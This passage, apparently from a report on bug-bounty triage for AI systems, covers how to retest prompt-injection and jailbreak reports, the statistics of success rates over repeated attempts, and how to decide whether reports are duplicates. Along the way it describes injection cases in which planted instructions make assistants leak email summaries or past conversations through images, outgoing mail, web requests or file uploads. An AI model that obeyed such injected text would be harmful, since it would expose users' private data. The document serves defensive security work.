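These differences matter for a bug report only when they change what the attack achieves. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, separated changes in wording from changes in substance. He asked seven commercial models, each through two access routes, to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, and sent each of 70 requests five times a day for two days. In twelve of the fourteen combinations of model and access route, the verdict on at least one request changed.

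The models' wording changed much more often than their verdicts. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5 varied its wording on all 70 requests through Anthropic's API, but its verdict on only 11. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without extra reasoning, and its verdict changed on four requests through Anthropic's API and on none through Amazon's Bedrock service. The difference in verdicts could be chance, but the passages it quoted as evidence also varied more through Anthropic's API, and that difference was statistically significant. A triager who tests the model through another company's service may therefore be testing a slightly different system.

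These percentages are for judging documents, which is a different task from resisting an attack, so they don't carry over. But the results suggest that at temperature zero, an attack that succeeds by a wide margin will usually keep working, while a borderline one may work on some attempts and fail on others.

Temperature zero gives more stable results, but it is also a poor choice for checking a report if the product runs at a higher temperature. It shows roughly the model's most likely response, so an attack that succeeds on three of ten tries in the real product might never succeed in the test.

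### What else can change between the report and the retest

Vendors often change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed the public documents of nine companies that sell access to models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but many also offer a general name that points to whichever version is current. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses the exact version behind the chatbot, so a researcher who attacks the chatbot often cannot find out which version they attacked.

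A model may change without notice before an attack is retested. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and monitored the probabilities they returned. At the six providers where changes were most frequent, they detected 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. At that rate, a report that waits 17 days for a ruling, as PromptArmor's report on OpenAI's log viewer did, has roughly a one in twenty chance that the model endpoint changes before the ruling. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and many changes would leave any particular attack unaffected, but a chatbot or agent has more parts that can change than a bare API.

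The system prompt is one of those parts. A vendor can rewrite it in minutes, and outsiders usually can't read it. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. The company blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A prompt injection that depended on some wording in the system prompt could stop working after such a change, even if nobody had meant to fix anything.

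Many products also have safety filters, separate programs that check what goes into the model or comes out of it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model can behave differently on the two services. A vendor can add or adjust a filter at any time, including on the day it receives a report.

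The researcher and triager may also be using different versions at the same time. In a staged rollout, a vendor releases a change to some users before others. A paying customer may get a different model, more tools or a longer memory than someone on a free account. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose API responses disclosed how it had routed a request. Rollouts and account tiers are plausible reasons for a failed retest, but there is little direct evidence on how often they cause one.

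A retest can also fail because the account or the conversation is different. Some assistants store facts about a user and use them in later chats. An attack that steals a user's past conversations won't work on a triager's new account, which has none. Earlier messages in a conversation are also part of the input, so a message that worked as the fifth turn may fail as the first. A researcher who tries again in the same chat after a refusal isn't repeating the test either, because the input now includes that refusal.

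Indirect prompt injection depends on content outside the product. The web page that carried the instructions may have changed or disappeared, or the product may have stopped fetching it. A retest can also fail because servers are overloaded. In the study of AI attackers, 91 of 1,135 calls to Anthropic returned an overload error. A triager should not count such an error as a failed attack, because the attack was not tested.

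The table shows what each side can do about these causes.

| Cause | Can the researcher record it? | Can the triager restore it? | What only the vendor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Only the result of each try | No, but they can try again | The random numbers, if the vendor keeps them |
| Temperature | Yes through an API, if the model obeys the setting | Under the same condition | The setting inside a finished product |
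| Server load and cache | Only the time of each try | No | Batch sizes and cache contents |
| Model version | The name the API returns, or the label in the product | Only if the vendor still offers that version | The exact version behind a general name |
| System prompt | No, unless the vendor publishes it | No | The text in use at the time |
| Safety filters | Only visible refusals and blocked replies | No | The filter's version and each decision |
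| Staged rollout | Only the time, account and region | No | Which accounts had the change |
| Account tier | Yes | Yes, with the same kind of account | Differences in routing between tiers |
| Stored memory | Yes, where the product displays it | Mostly, by entering it again | Which memories the product loaded |
| Earlier turns | Yes, with a full transcript | The user's messages, though the replies may differ | Anything the product cut from a long conversation |
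| Web content | Yes, by saving a copy | Yes, by putting the copy online | What the product actually fetched |

A researcher can often record conditions that the triager cannot restore, and these details are still worth sending. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a study of how predictable the models' picks are, shows how much an outsider can record. Its log includes the model name in each request and in each response, the server's address, the settings, a three-minute time window and the fact that each call began a fresh conversation. It lists default settings as unknown where the provider did not disclose them. The time is probably the most useful of these details in a bug report, because a vendor can use it to look up what it was running.

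### Three explanations for a failed retest

A triager can learn very little from one failed retest, because the attack may never have worked, may work only on some tries, or may have worked until the vendor changed something. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have no separate label for each of these cases, although each needs a different response. A report of an attack that never worked should be closed, an attack that works sometimes needs a fix, and an attack that stopped working needs a check of whether the flaw is really gone.

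An honest researcher can report an attack that never worked. The assistant may have written that it had sent the summary when it had sent nothing. Or the result may have come from the researcher's own setup, such as a stored memory that told the assistant to trust messages like the one used in the attack. Test data in the log of the researcher's server, as in the Notion case, rules out an invented result, even if every retest fails. To rule out the setup as the cause, the researcher can repeat the attack from a new account. If there is no outside record and the researcher can't repeat the attack, closing the report is reasonable, though the attack may have worked.

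If an attack works only some of the time, successes and failures should be mixed together over the same period, so the researcher needs to record the failures too. One screenshot of a success looks the same whether the attack works nine times in ten or once in a thousand. After a failed retest, the most useful step is for the researcher to try again immediately. If the attack still succeeds for the researcher, the vendor has not stopped it for everyone, and the triager's retest failed by chance or because of some difference between the two accounts.

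The researcher and triager can test whether their results differ because of their accounts or by chance. They run the attack within the same hour, more than once each, then trade test accounts and repeat it. If the attack works on only one account, whoever uses it, the cause is probably the account's tier, its stored memory or a staged rollout. If both accounts produce some successes and some failures, the cause is probably chance. Neither person needs access to the vendor's systems.

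If the vendor changed something, the researcher's own attempts should also start to fail, and the successes should all come before some date. If the vendor still offers an older version of the model through an API, the researcher can try the attack on both versions. An attack that works on the old version and fails on the new one points to the model as the cause. If it fails on both, the change may have been in the system prompt or a filter, which the API may not include. The researcher can also save the product's replies to some unrelated questions. A noticeable shift in these on the same date is evidence of a general update, though at ordinary settings it takes repeated samples to be sure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects such changes from ordinary replies and tests it on 131 endpoints.

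Without records, it may be impossible to tell whether an attack failed on retest because of bad luck or because the vendor changed something. Embrace The Red's account of the attack on Claude, which worked on an unrecorded first try and then failed for some time, fits both explanations. A change can also lower an attack's success rate without ending it. If the email attack went from working three times in ten to three in a hundred, most retests would fail, and the researcher and triager would need a count of attempts from before and after the change to notice the difference.

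A vendor that finds the attack has stopped working should still ask why. A new model may just happen to ignore the researcher's wording while the root cause remains, and tianpan.co warns that a type of attack may return in a later version. A triager can often test the ordinary software directly. For the image leaks in Notion and OpenAI's log viewer, that would mean checking whether the assistant can contact an unknown server at all.

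The vendor has the best evidence about most of these causes. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that agent operators log the full input to the model, its output, each tool call and its result, and every retry and filter decision. A vendor that kept such logs could look up the researcher's original attempt instead of trying to reproduce it, provided the researcher supplied the time and the account or conversation. However, a triager at an outside platform may not have access to the logs, and the vendor, which does, would also have to pay any bounty.

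## How many attempts it takes to confirm a finding

A triager who can't see the vendor's logs has to repeat the attack and count the successes. The email assistant leaks its summary on 30% of tries, so a triager who tries the attack three times has about a one in three chance of missing the flaw.

### The chance of missing a real attack

Let p be the attack's success rate and n the number of tries. Each try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next, and if conditions stay the same throughout, these probabilities multiply:

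chance of no success in n tries = (1 − p)^n

For the email assistant and three tries, this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. A triager who wants a 95% chance of at least one success has to bring this figure down to 5%. Solving for n, with ln for the natural logarithm, gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

At a success rate of 30% the answer is 8.4, so the triager needs nine tries.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 1 try | In 3 tries | In 10 tries | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one success |
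|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

The triager can also use the formula to check a researcher's claim. If the researcher reports a success rate of 30% and the triager sees no successes in nine tries, the chance of that result is only 4% if the reported rate is correct. Either the claim is probably too high or the two are testing under different conditions. The nine failures don't show that the attack never works, because an attack with a true rate of 10% would fail nine times in a row 39% of the time.

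In practice, attempts are only approximately independent. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) planted instructions in material that a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to summarize. The results varied 1.24 times as much as they would have if the attempts were independent.

They then estimated how often their best type of attack, which worked about half the time, would succeed at least once in ten tries. They got 99.6% for an attacker who varied the prompt and 93.6% for one who kept resending the same prompt. The 50% success rate was an average over prompts, so an attacker who resends one prompt may be stuck with a weak one. The estimate rests on one small model, and the team did not keep the raw results. Triagers should use the success rate of the reported attack, if the researcher gives one, rather than a typical rate for attacks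 of that kind.

### Testing for a success rate of 50%

Some programs accept only attacks that work often enough. OpenAI (2026), for example, requires prompt injections reported to its safety bounty program to work at least half the time. To apply such a rule, a triager has to choose a number of tries. Suppose they run the attack ten times and accept the report if it succeeds at least five times. The chance of exactly k successes in n tries is:

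C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tries succeed. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% meets the rule, but it fails a ten-try check about 38% of the time. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of success and failure, 386 contain four successes or fewer.

| True success rate | Chance of passing "5 of 10" | "10 of 20" | "50 of 100" |
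|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

More tries make it easier to tell an attack that works 30% of the time from one that works 70% of the time, but they don't help with an attack right at the 50% threshold. Its chance of passing falls toward 50% as the number of tries grows, because a result of exactly half, which counts as a pass, becomes less likely.

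A researcher's count has the same uncertainty. Statisticians express it as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.96

If an attack succeeds in five of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 24% to 76%, so it may work as rarely as one time in four or as often as three times in four.

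Doubling the number of tries doesn't narrow the range very much. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, with 20 tries for each position of the injected text. When the text was in the first tool result the agent read, the attack succeeded 12 times, a measured rate of 60%. The interval was 39% to 78%, so the true rate could still be below 50%. A researcher needs at least 15 successes in 20 tries for the whole interval to lie above 50%. When the text was in the fourth or fifth result, the attack never succeeded, but the interval still reached 16%. Because position alone made this difference, a researcher should report exactly where the text was.

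### Measured success rates over repeated attempts

Vendors have started to publish success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results published with the model in July 2026, includes such rates and describes two rounds of testing that are relevant here.

The first round used a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other AI developers. It has 28 scenarios in which attackers use injected text to try to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. The attacks came from a public competition, and the builders kept 1,130 that transferred well between models. The second round used attackers that had refined their attacks by interacting with models. They had 200 attempts at each scenario in coding and in computer use, where the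 model operates a screen, and ten at each in web browsing.

The table covers models with extended thinking, which reason at length before they answer. The last column applies 1 − (1 − p)^n to the single-attempt rate, assuming that every scenario is equally easy to attack.

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Measured chance or share with at least one success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
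| Claude Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5, browsing | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 scenarios (9%) | 31% |

Anthropic was comparing its own product with competitors'. It tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include some, so the comparison does not obviously favor Claude. But only some of the models were in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable for that reason.

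The formula's predictions are too high in every row because scenarios differ in how easy they are to attack. In computer use, the clearest case, attackers succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. The other 13 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out the mathematics of this for jailbreaks. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed success rate and that tries at the same request are independent. They also assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests that still haven't worked after N tries is then approximately:

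C × N^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests that still fail after N tries shrinks much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. In one simulation, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so a single try succeeds 9% of the time on average. If every request had that success rate, practically all of them would work within 100 tries. With the beta distribution, more than a quarter still wouldn't. Using 100 tries per request on real models, the paper's method predicted the share that would work within 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler estimate.

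OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite order of robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, indirect prompt injections succeeded on 2.94% of attempts against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. In Anthropic's tests, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the companies used different attacks and counted successes differently. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

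The newest figures come from a tracker run by Gray Swan. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the chance of a successful injection within 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks are all different, not repeats of one. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't measure how often one reported message will work if a triager sends it 15 times.

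In earlier results, successes also added up more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, while the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports success rates of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th in a computer-use test, but no successes in 200 attempts in a coding test. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an older Gray Swan competition in which participants broke every agent they attacked, although only about one chat in 25 produced a violation.

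### Arguments for and against a minimum success rate

The main argument against a threshold is that attackers can try more than once. An attack that works 2% of the time would fail a 50% threshold, but over 100 independent tries it has an 87% chance of working at least once (1 − 0.98^100). An attacker who sent the email assistant one message a day would have a 45% chance of getting at least one summary within 30 days.

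An attacker can also reach many people with a single message. If 1,000 users' assistants read it and each has a 2% chance of leaking its user's data, 20 users lose data on average. Anthropic similarly warns in its system card that one injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page.

The blog post on tianpan.co argues against the threshold by calculating that if an agent makes a million tool calls a day and an injection that transfers money works 8% of the time, there would be 80,000 unauthorized transfers a day. That would be true only if the attacker's text reached the agent on every call. If it reached the agent on 1,000 calls, there would be about 80 transfers, which is still a serious problem. The general argument holds, but the number of victims depends as much on how many calls the attack reaches as on its success rate, so a report on a prompt injection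 should estimate both.

A measured success rate also understates what an attacker can do, because attackers rewrite attacks that fail, and a weak attack may become a strong one. *IterInject* (2026) tested a system that uses feedback from failed injections to improve the next version, running it against four models in 248 cases each. The first version of the attack worked in 19 of the 992 cases, and by the end the system had succeeded in 635. The study's average number of rounds for one model is too low to fit these counts, so the split between first and later successes is probably less reliable than the total.

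First-try success rates can also misrank attacks by severity. Feng and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking GPT-4.1-mini. The method that makes small changes to the text of a request succeeded less often on a single try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A threshold based on the single-try rate would have favored the method less useful to an attacker who keeps trying.

These arguments assume that nobody notices the failed attempts. Anthropic says that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. Suppose the vendor has a 5% chance of catching and blocking the attacker after each failed attempt. The chance that an attack with a 2% success rate ever succeeds is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or 29%, however long the attacker keeps trying. This is well below 87% but well above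 the 2% a triager would measure. Detection gives much less protection when the attacker sends the same message to 1,000 people at once.

Review time is one good reason to have a threshold. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a triager needs five tries for an attack that works half the time and 149 for one that works 2% of the time. If each manual try takes two minutes, the first takes ten minutes and the second about five hours. A HackerOne analyst handles roughly 350 reports a month, which leaves less than half an hour for each.

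The second reason is that a claim of a low success rate is very hard to disprove. If a researcher says an attack works half the time, five failures in a row are good evidence against the claim, because a real 50% attack would fail five times in a row only 3% of the time. If the researcher says 1%, a triager who sees 20 failures has learned almost nothing, because a real 1% attack would fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time. Someone who submits invented reports can always reply that the triager should have tried more times. tianpan.co, which opposes the threshold, expects a new AI program to spend its first month sorting through noise, because many people have saved an impressive chat and will submit it on the first day.

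Third, a reliable attack makes it easier to check the repair. If an attack worked 50% of the time before a fix, five failed attempts afterward are good evidence that something changed. The vendor would need about 150 failed attempts to reach similar confidence for an attack that worked 2% of the time. A researcher who makes the attack more reliable before reporting it saves the vendor work.

When test data in the researcher's server log already proves that an attack worked, review takes less work and the difficulty of disproving the claim matters less. The triager then only needs to know how often the attack works to decide how serious it is. A single threshold for both whether an attack works and how often it works rejects a well-documented attack that succeeds 20% of the time along with an invented one.

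tianpan.co proposes that researchers report the success rate over at least 20 attempts, together with the model version, the settings and a transcript of at least one success. Its example is 12 successes in 50 tries. The interval for that result is 14% to 37%, which is wide but useful, and the triager needs only 11 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a success at that rate. If they see none in 20, the claim is almost certainly wrong for the conditions they are testing, because the chance of that is 0.4%. A rule like this still leaves the lowest rates out of reach. An honest researcher with a 2% attack would see no success at all in two thirds of such 20-try tests.

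The post also suggests paying in proportion to the success rate. This makes sense if each victim reads the attacker's message once, since an attack that works 80% of the time then harms 40 times as many people as one that works 2% of the time. If the attacker has one target and can retry 100 times, the first attack is almost certain to work and the second has an 87% chance, so a payment 40 times as large would be hard to justify.

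Vendors treat low success rates as a concern when they test their own products. After adding new safeguards, Anthropic measured a success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, against an attacker with 100 attempts per test environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk. OpenAI's published average of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is far below the 50% it asks of outside researchers. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a low average can include a few attacks that work most of the time, and bounty programs most want to receive those. But if models keep improving, fewer of the remaining attacks will meet a fixed threshold, and those that don't may still be worth fixing.

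### Testing whether a fix holds

After a repair, the vendor wants to show that the attack no longer works, which takes more tries than showing that it does. One success proves that an attack is possible, while a failure proves very little. If none of n tries succeeds, the highest success rate that still has a 5% chance of producing that result is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit falls to 9.5% after 30 attempts without a success, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. When the limit is small, it is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of attempts. A vendor that reruns the email attack ten times and sees no leak therefore can't rule out a success rate of 26%, close to the original 30%.

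The original 30% was also an estimate. Suppose the attack worked on three of ten tries before the fix and none of ten after it. If the fix did nothing and the three successes fell at random among the 20 tries, all three would land in the first ten about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the fix worked. With nine successes in 30 tries before and none in 30 after, that chance is about one in a thousand. The vendor can make this comparison only if the researcher also counted the failures.

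Even 30 failed attempts may not show that a fix has stopped the attack. If the fix reduced the success rate from 30% to 3%, the vendor would still have a 40% chance of seeing no successes in 30 attempts. An attacker who reached 1,000 users would then have about 30 victims instead of 300. The vendor could reasonably call the fix an improvement, but would be wrong to close the report as fully resolved.

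Anthropic's system card reports one clear improvement and one unclear result. In the coding test, Anthropic added probes, which inspect what the model reads and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking fell from 0.56% to 0.18% of 8,000 attempts, or from roughly 45 successes to 14, and the number of vulnerable scenarios fell from 13 to four. In the computer-use test without extended thinking, successes rose from 11 to 12 in 2,800 attempts after the same kind of safeguard was added. Anthropic rightly calls that difference noise, and a fall from 12 to 11 would not have shown that the safeguard worked either.

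For web browsing, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. By the same formula, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to attackers of this kind.

The calculations so far cover only the exact attack in the report, and repeating that attack cannot show whether similar ones still work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They trained a small model to resist prompt injection, using two collections of successful attacks. The model trained on the larger collection (7,132 attacks) was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller collection (4,282 attacks). At its worst, it failed on 19 of 40 difficult tasks,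 compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The researchers attribute this to the larger collection consisting mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

This test is small, with only 40 tasks, but the researchers found the same pattern in three of their four setups. They then built a training method that rewards attacks for using new techniques. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the resulting agents, but attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A vendor that tested only standard attacks would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

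A vendor should divide its retests between the reported wording and new wordings that aim for the same effect. Retesting the reported wording shows whether the fix did anything, and testing new ones shows whether it covers more than that one message. If the assistant leaks on one of 100 new wordings, the vendor learns more than it would from 100 more runs of the original without a leak.

A repair in ordinary software needs far fewer retests, because a tester can check it without the model. The vendor can test a repair to the model or a filter much more easily than an outside triager can. It can send 300 attempts automatically and repeat them after each model update, while a triager who types each attempt into a chat window, at two minutes per try, would need ten hours.

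## When different reports are ruled duplicates

A report of an attack that works on every try can still earn nothing if the triager rules it a duplicate. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* defines a duplicate only as a report of a vulnerability that someone has already reported. Bugcrowd also refuses payment for known issues that the program's owner has entered into its system. A triager can't decide from these definitions alone whether two reports describe the same vulnerability.

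The usual method is to count the fixes needed. *Duplicate, related or known vulnerability reports*, Anderson's guide for programs on Intigriti, recommends asking whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the other. If so, the later report is a duplicate, but if each needs its own fix, both count.

Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* applies this method to ordinary websites. Suppose a researcher finds ten places where a site is open to SQL injection, meaning that text typed into the site can reach the database as a command. Each place probably needs its own repair, so the program should pay for each. Now suppose a site has no defense against forged requests on any of its 50 pages, and the researcher reports them all. One standard protection will usually cover every page, so the program pays once. If 45 of the pages already had the protection, the remaining five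 would count as five flaws.

HackerOne is somewhat more generous. Its *Detailed Platform Standards* recommends full payment for roughly the first three reports that reveal a widespread flaw. After that, if the same fix would cover a new report, a program can close it as a duplicate or pay a reduced amount. Programs can opt out of these standards. HackerOne's guidance is not entirely consistent. *Agentic Duplicate Detection*, a guide to its software for finding matching reports, says that two SQL injection flaws in different parts of a site are not duplicates even if they have the same root cause.

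### Why "prompt injection" is a poor label

These rules work reasonably well for SQL injection, because the name describes a defect in the code and the location shows a developer what to repair. "Prompt injection" describes only how an attacker's instructions reached the model. Two reports with that title may describe flaws that need different repairs, but a triager who mistakes the title for the root cause will treat them as the same flaw. Location doesn't help much either, because HackerOne compares the page or component each report concerns, and nearly every report on an assistant concerns the same chat window.

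In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025), the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argued that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection. His example is an assistant that answers questions about a user's email, so it must read messages from strangers. In each of three attacks, a stranger's message makes the assistant leak a summary of the user's mail, which might include a login code.

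| Leak | How the summary leaves | Thacker's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | The user's browser loads an image whose address contains the summary | Load images only from trusted sites, or only after the user approves |
| Sent email | The assistant emails the summary to the attacker | Ask the user to approve all outgoing messages |
| Web request | The assistant opens a web address that contains the summary | Forbid web requests, ask the user to approve them, or allow only addresses the user supplied |

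Repairing one of these leaves the other two open. If the vendor stops loading images, the assistant can still email the summary to a stranger. User approval is among the repairs for all three, but the vendor would have to add it in different places, because the user's browser loads the image while the assistant's own tools send the email and open the web address. Bugcrowd's principle is that a program should pay for each valid finding that makes it change something, so the vendor would owe three bounties.

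One rule in a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they reach a site, may stop ten SQL injection attacks. Bugcrowd still counts ten flaws, because the faulty code is still there and somebody will eventually get past the firewall. The same reasoning applies to the email assistant's three leaks, though a program manager could argue that one line in the system prompt, telling the model to ignore instructions in emails, would address them all. Thacker recommends such lines but says that attackers can usually get around them.

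Thacker writes that some program managers and developers treat reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, and that this has cost him and his friends money. He names no programs and gives no count, and the 95% figure is his own estimate. He would earn more if programs merged fewer reports. But his argument doesn't always favor researchers. If the root cause is that the application loads images from anywhere, every later report of the same image leak is a duplicate, however original the message that triggered it.

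### Would repairing one flaw stop the other attack?

A triager can apply Thacker's argument to any two reports by asking whether fixing the flaw described in the earlier one would also stop the attack in the later one.

The test is hard to apply because triagers usually rule before anyone has designed the repair. GitLab, for example, tells its staff to close duplicate and invalid reports immediately after dealing with the most urgent new ones. The triager therefore has to predict how the vendor will repair the product. The vendor can check that prediction later by running the second attack repeatedly on the repaired product.

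Two reports may use different wordings of the same jailbreak. If the vendor retrains the model to resist the technique, both wordings should stop working, and the later report is a duplicate. If the vendor only blocks the earlier wording, the later one still works, and a strict reading of the test would count it as a new flaw. That seems wrong. Bugcrowd reasons that a firewall that blocks several flaws doesn't make them one flaw, and by the same logic, a filter that blocks only one wording shouldn't make the other a separate flaw.

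Programs have good reasons not to pay for every wording. A bounty pays for information that helps a vendor fix something, and a new wording of a known jailbreak usually leads to the same fix. Automated systems such as the one in *IterInject* can also produce new wordings easily, so a program that paid for each one could receive more claims than it could review. The study that Help Net Security described suggests that extra wordings may not even be useful for training. A report of a new technique is different, and HackerOne recommends full payment when a later report changes how the vendor has to fix the problem.

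The date of a report can also change the ruling, because HackerOne counts a way around a completed repair as a new vulnerability. In its example, a vendor blocks an attack with a firewall rule and marks the report as resolved. The researcher then finds a variation that gets through, and the vendor owes a second, identical bounty. Two wordings of a jailbreak could therefore earn one bounty if both are reported before the repair and two if one is reported afterward, so a researcher might profit by holding one back. HackerOne forbids this, but a program can hardly prove when a researcher thought of a wording. The rule could also commit a vendor to paying for new wordings indefinitely. A program that can only block individual wordings should probably state in advance which variations it will pay for.

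One injection route can reach two tools, as in Thacker's example, where one email can trigger several leaks. Reports about the two tools are separate if each tool needs its own check. If both tools already depend on a shared approval step that the attacker has found a way to skip, repairing that step stops both attacks, and the later report is a duplicate.

Instructions hidden in an email or a web page might make an agent open an address that contains private data. Restricting the addresses that the agent's tool can open stops both attacks, so the vendor should pay once. However, the email or web route can also have a defect of its own.

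TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* describes such a case, found by the security company Oasis Security. A link could open a new Claude chat with hidden instructions already filled in. These could make Claude search the user's past conversations and upload the results to the attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API. Another flaw let an address on Anthropic's site redirect visitors anywhere, so an attacker could have disguised the link as a legitimate advertisement. According to Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, Anthropic fixed the hidden-instruction flaw first and was still working on the rest, so these were separate repairs.

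The upload looks like the leak that Embrace The Red had described in October 2025. Under the same-fix test, that part of the report was a duplicate, but the prefilled link and the redirect were new. A triager should not reject the whole report because one part is old. HackerOne recommends judging a chain of flaws by its overall effect, even if the program already knows about one of them.

When the same flaw appears in two products that share a model, whether the reports are duplicates depends on whether the vendor will repair the model or the products. Retraining the model could stop a jailbreak in both products, if both receive the new version. An image leak needs a repair in each product, unless they also share the code that displays replies. The Files API leak is harder to classify. Embrace The Red found it in Claude's code sandbox, and PromptArmor later found it in Anthropic's Cowork.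 Anthropic might stop both leaks with one change to a shared component, or it might have to change each product. An outsider can't tell which, so a vendor that closes the later report as a duplicate should explain where the shared repair is.

HackerOne's standards also recommend a full bounty for a later report if it describes the flaw in a clearly separate product line and shows that the problem extends further than the program had assumed. Such a report may be valuable even if the repair is the same, because the vendor might otherwise have repaired only one product.

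When one technique works against several vendors' products, each vendor has to fix its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the security researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal access keys and tokens through agents from all three companies. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft's GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount.

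### Weaknesses the vendor cannot repair

The test fails when nobody will ever repair the earlier flaw, because a program could then use the test to justify paying for every later report or for none. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), a post on a security blog, argues that vendors can't fix prompt injection. It says that blocking one message does little for users because researchers often find another that works the same day.

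It is probably best to treat the model's general tendency to follow injected instructions as one known weakness, and to apply the test only to defects the vendor can repair. The program would then close a report showing only that a new message can mislead the model, but would still consider a report that the misled model can email private data without approval. mbgsec makes the related point that an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. This makes the agent's permissions the natural place for repairs.

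Anderson suggests that programs temporarily exclude a widespread type of flaw while they repair it, and still treat reports that arrived before the exclusion as valid. An exclusion for a permanent weakness would never end, so the program has to word it narrowly. A broad exclusion can discourage useful reports, as Google's entry about data leaks in Antigravity did.

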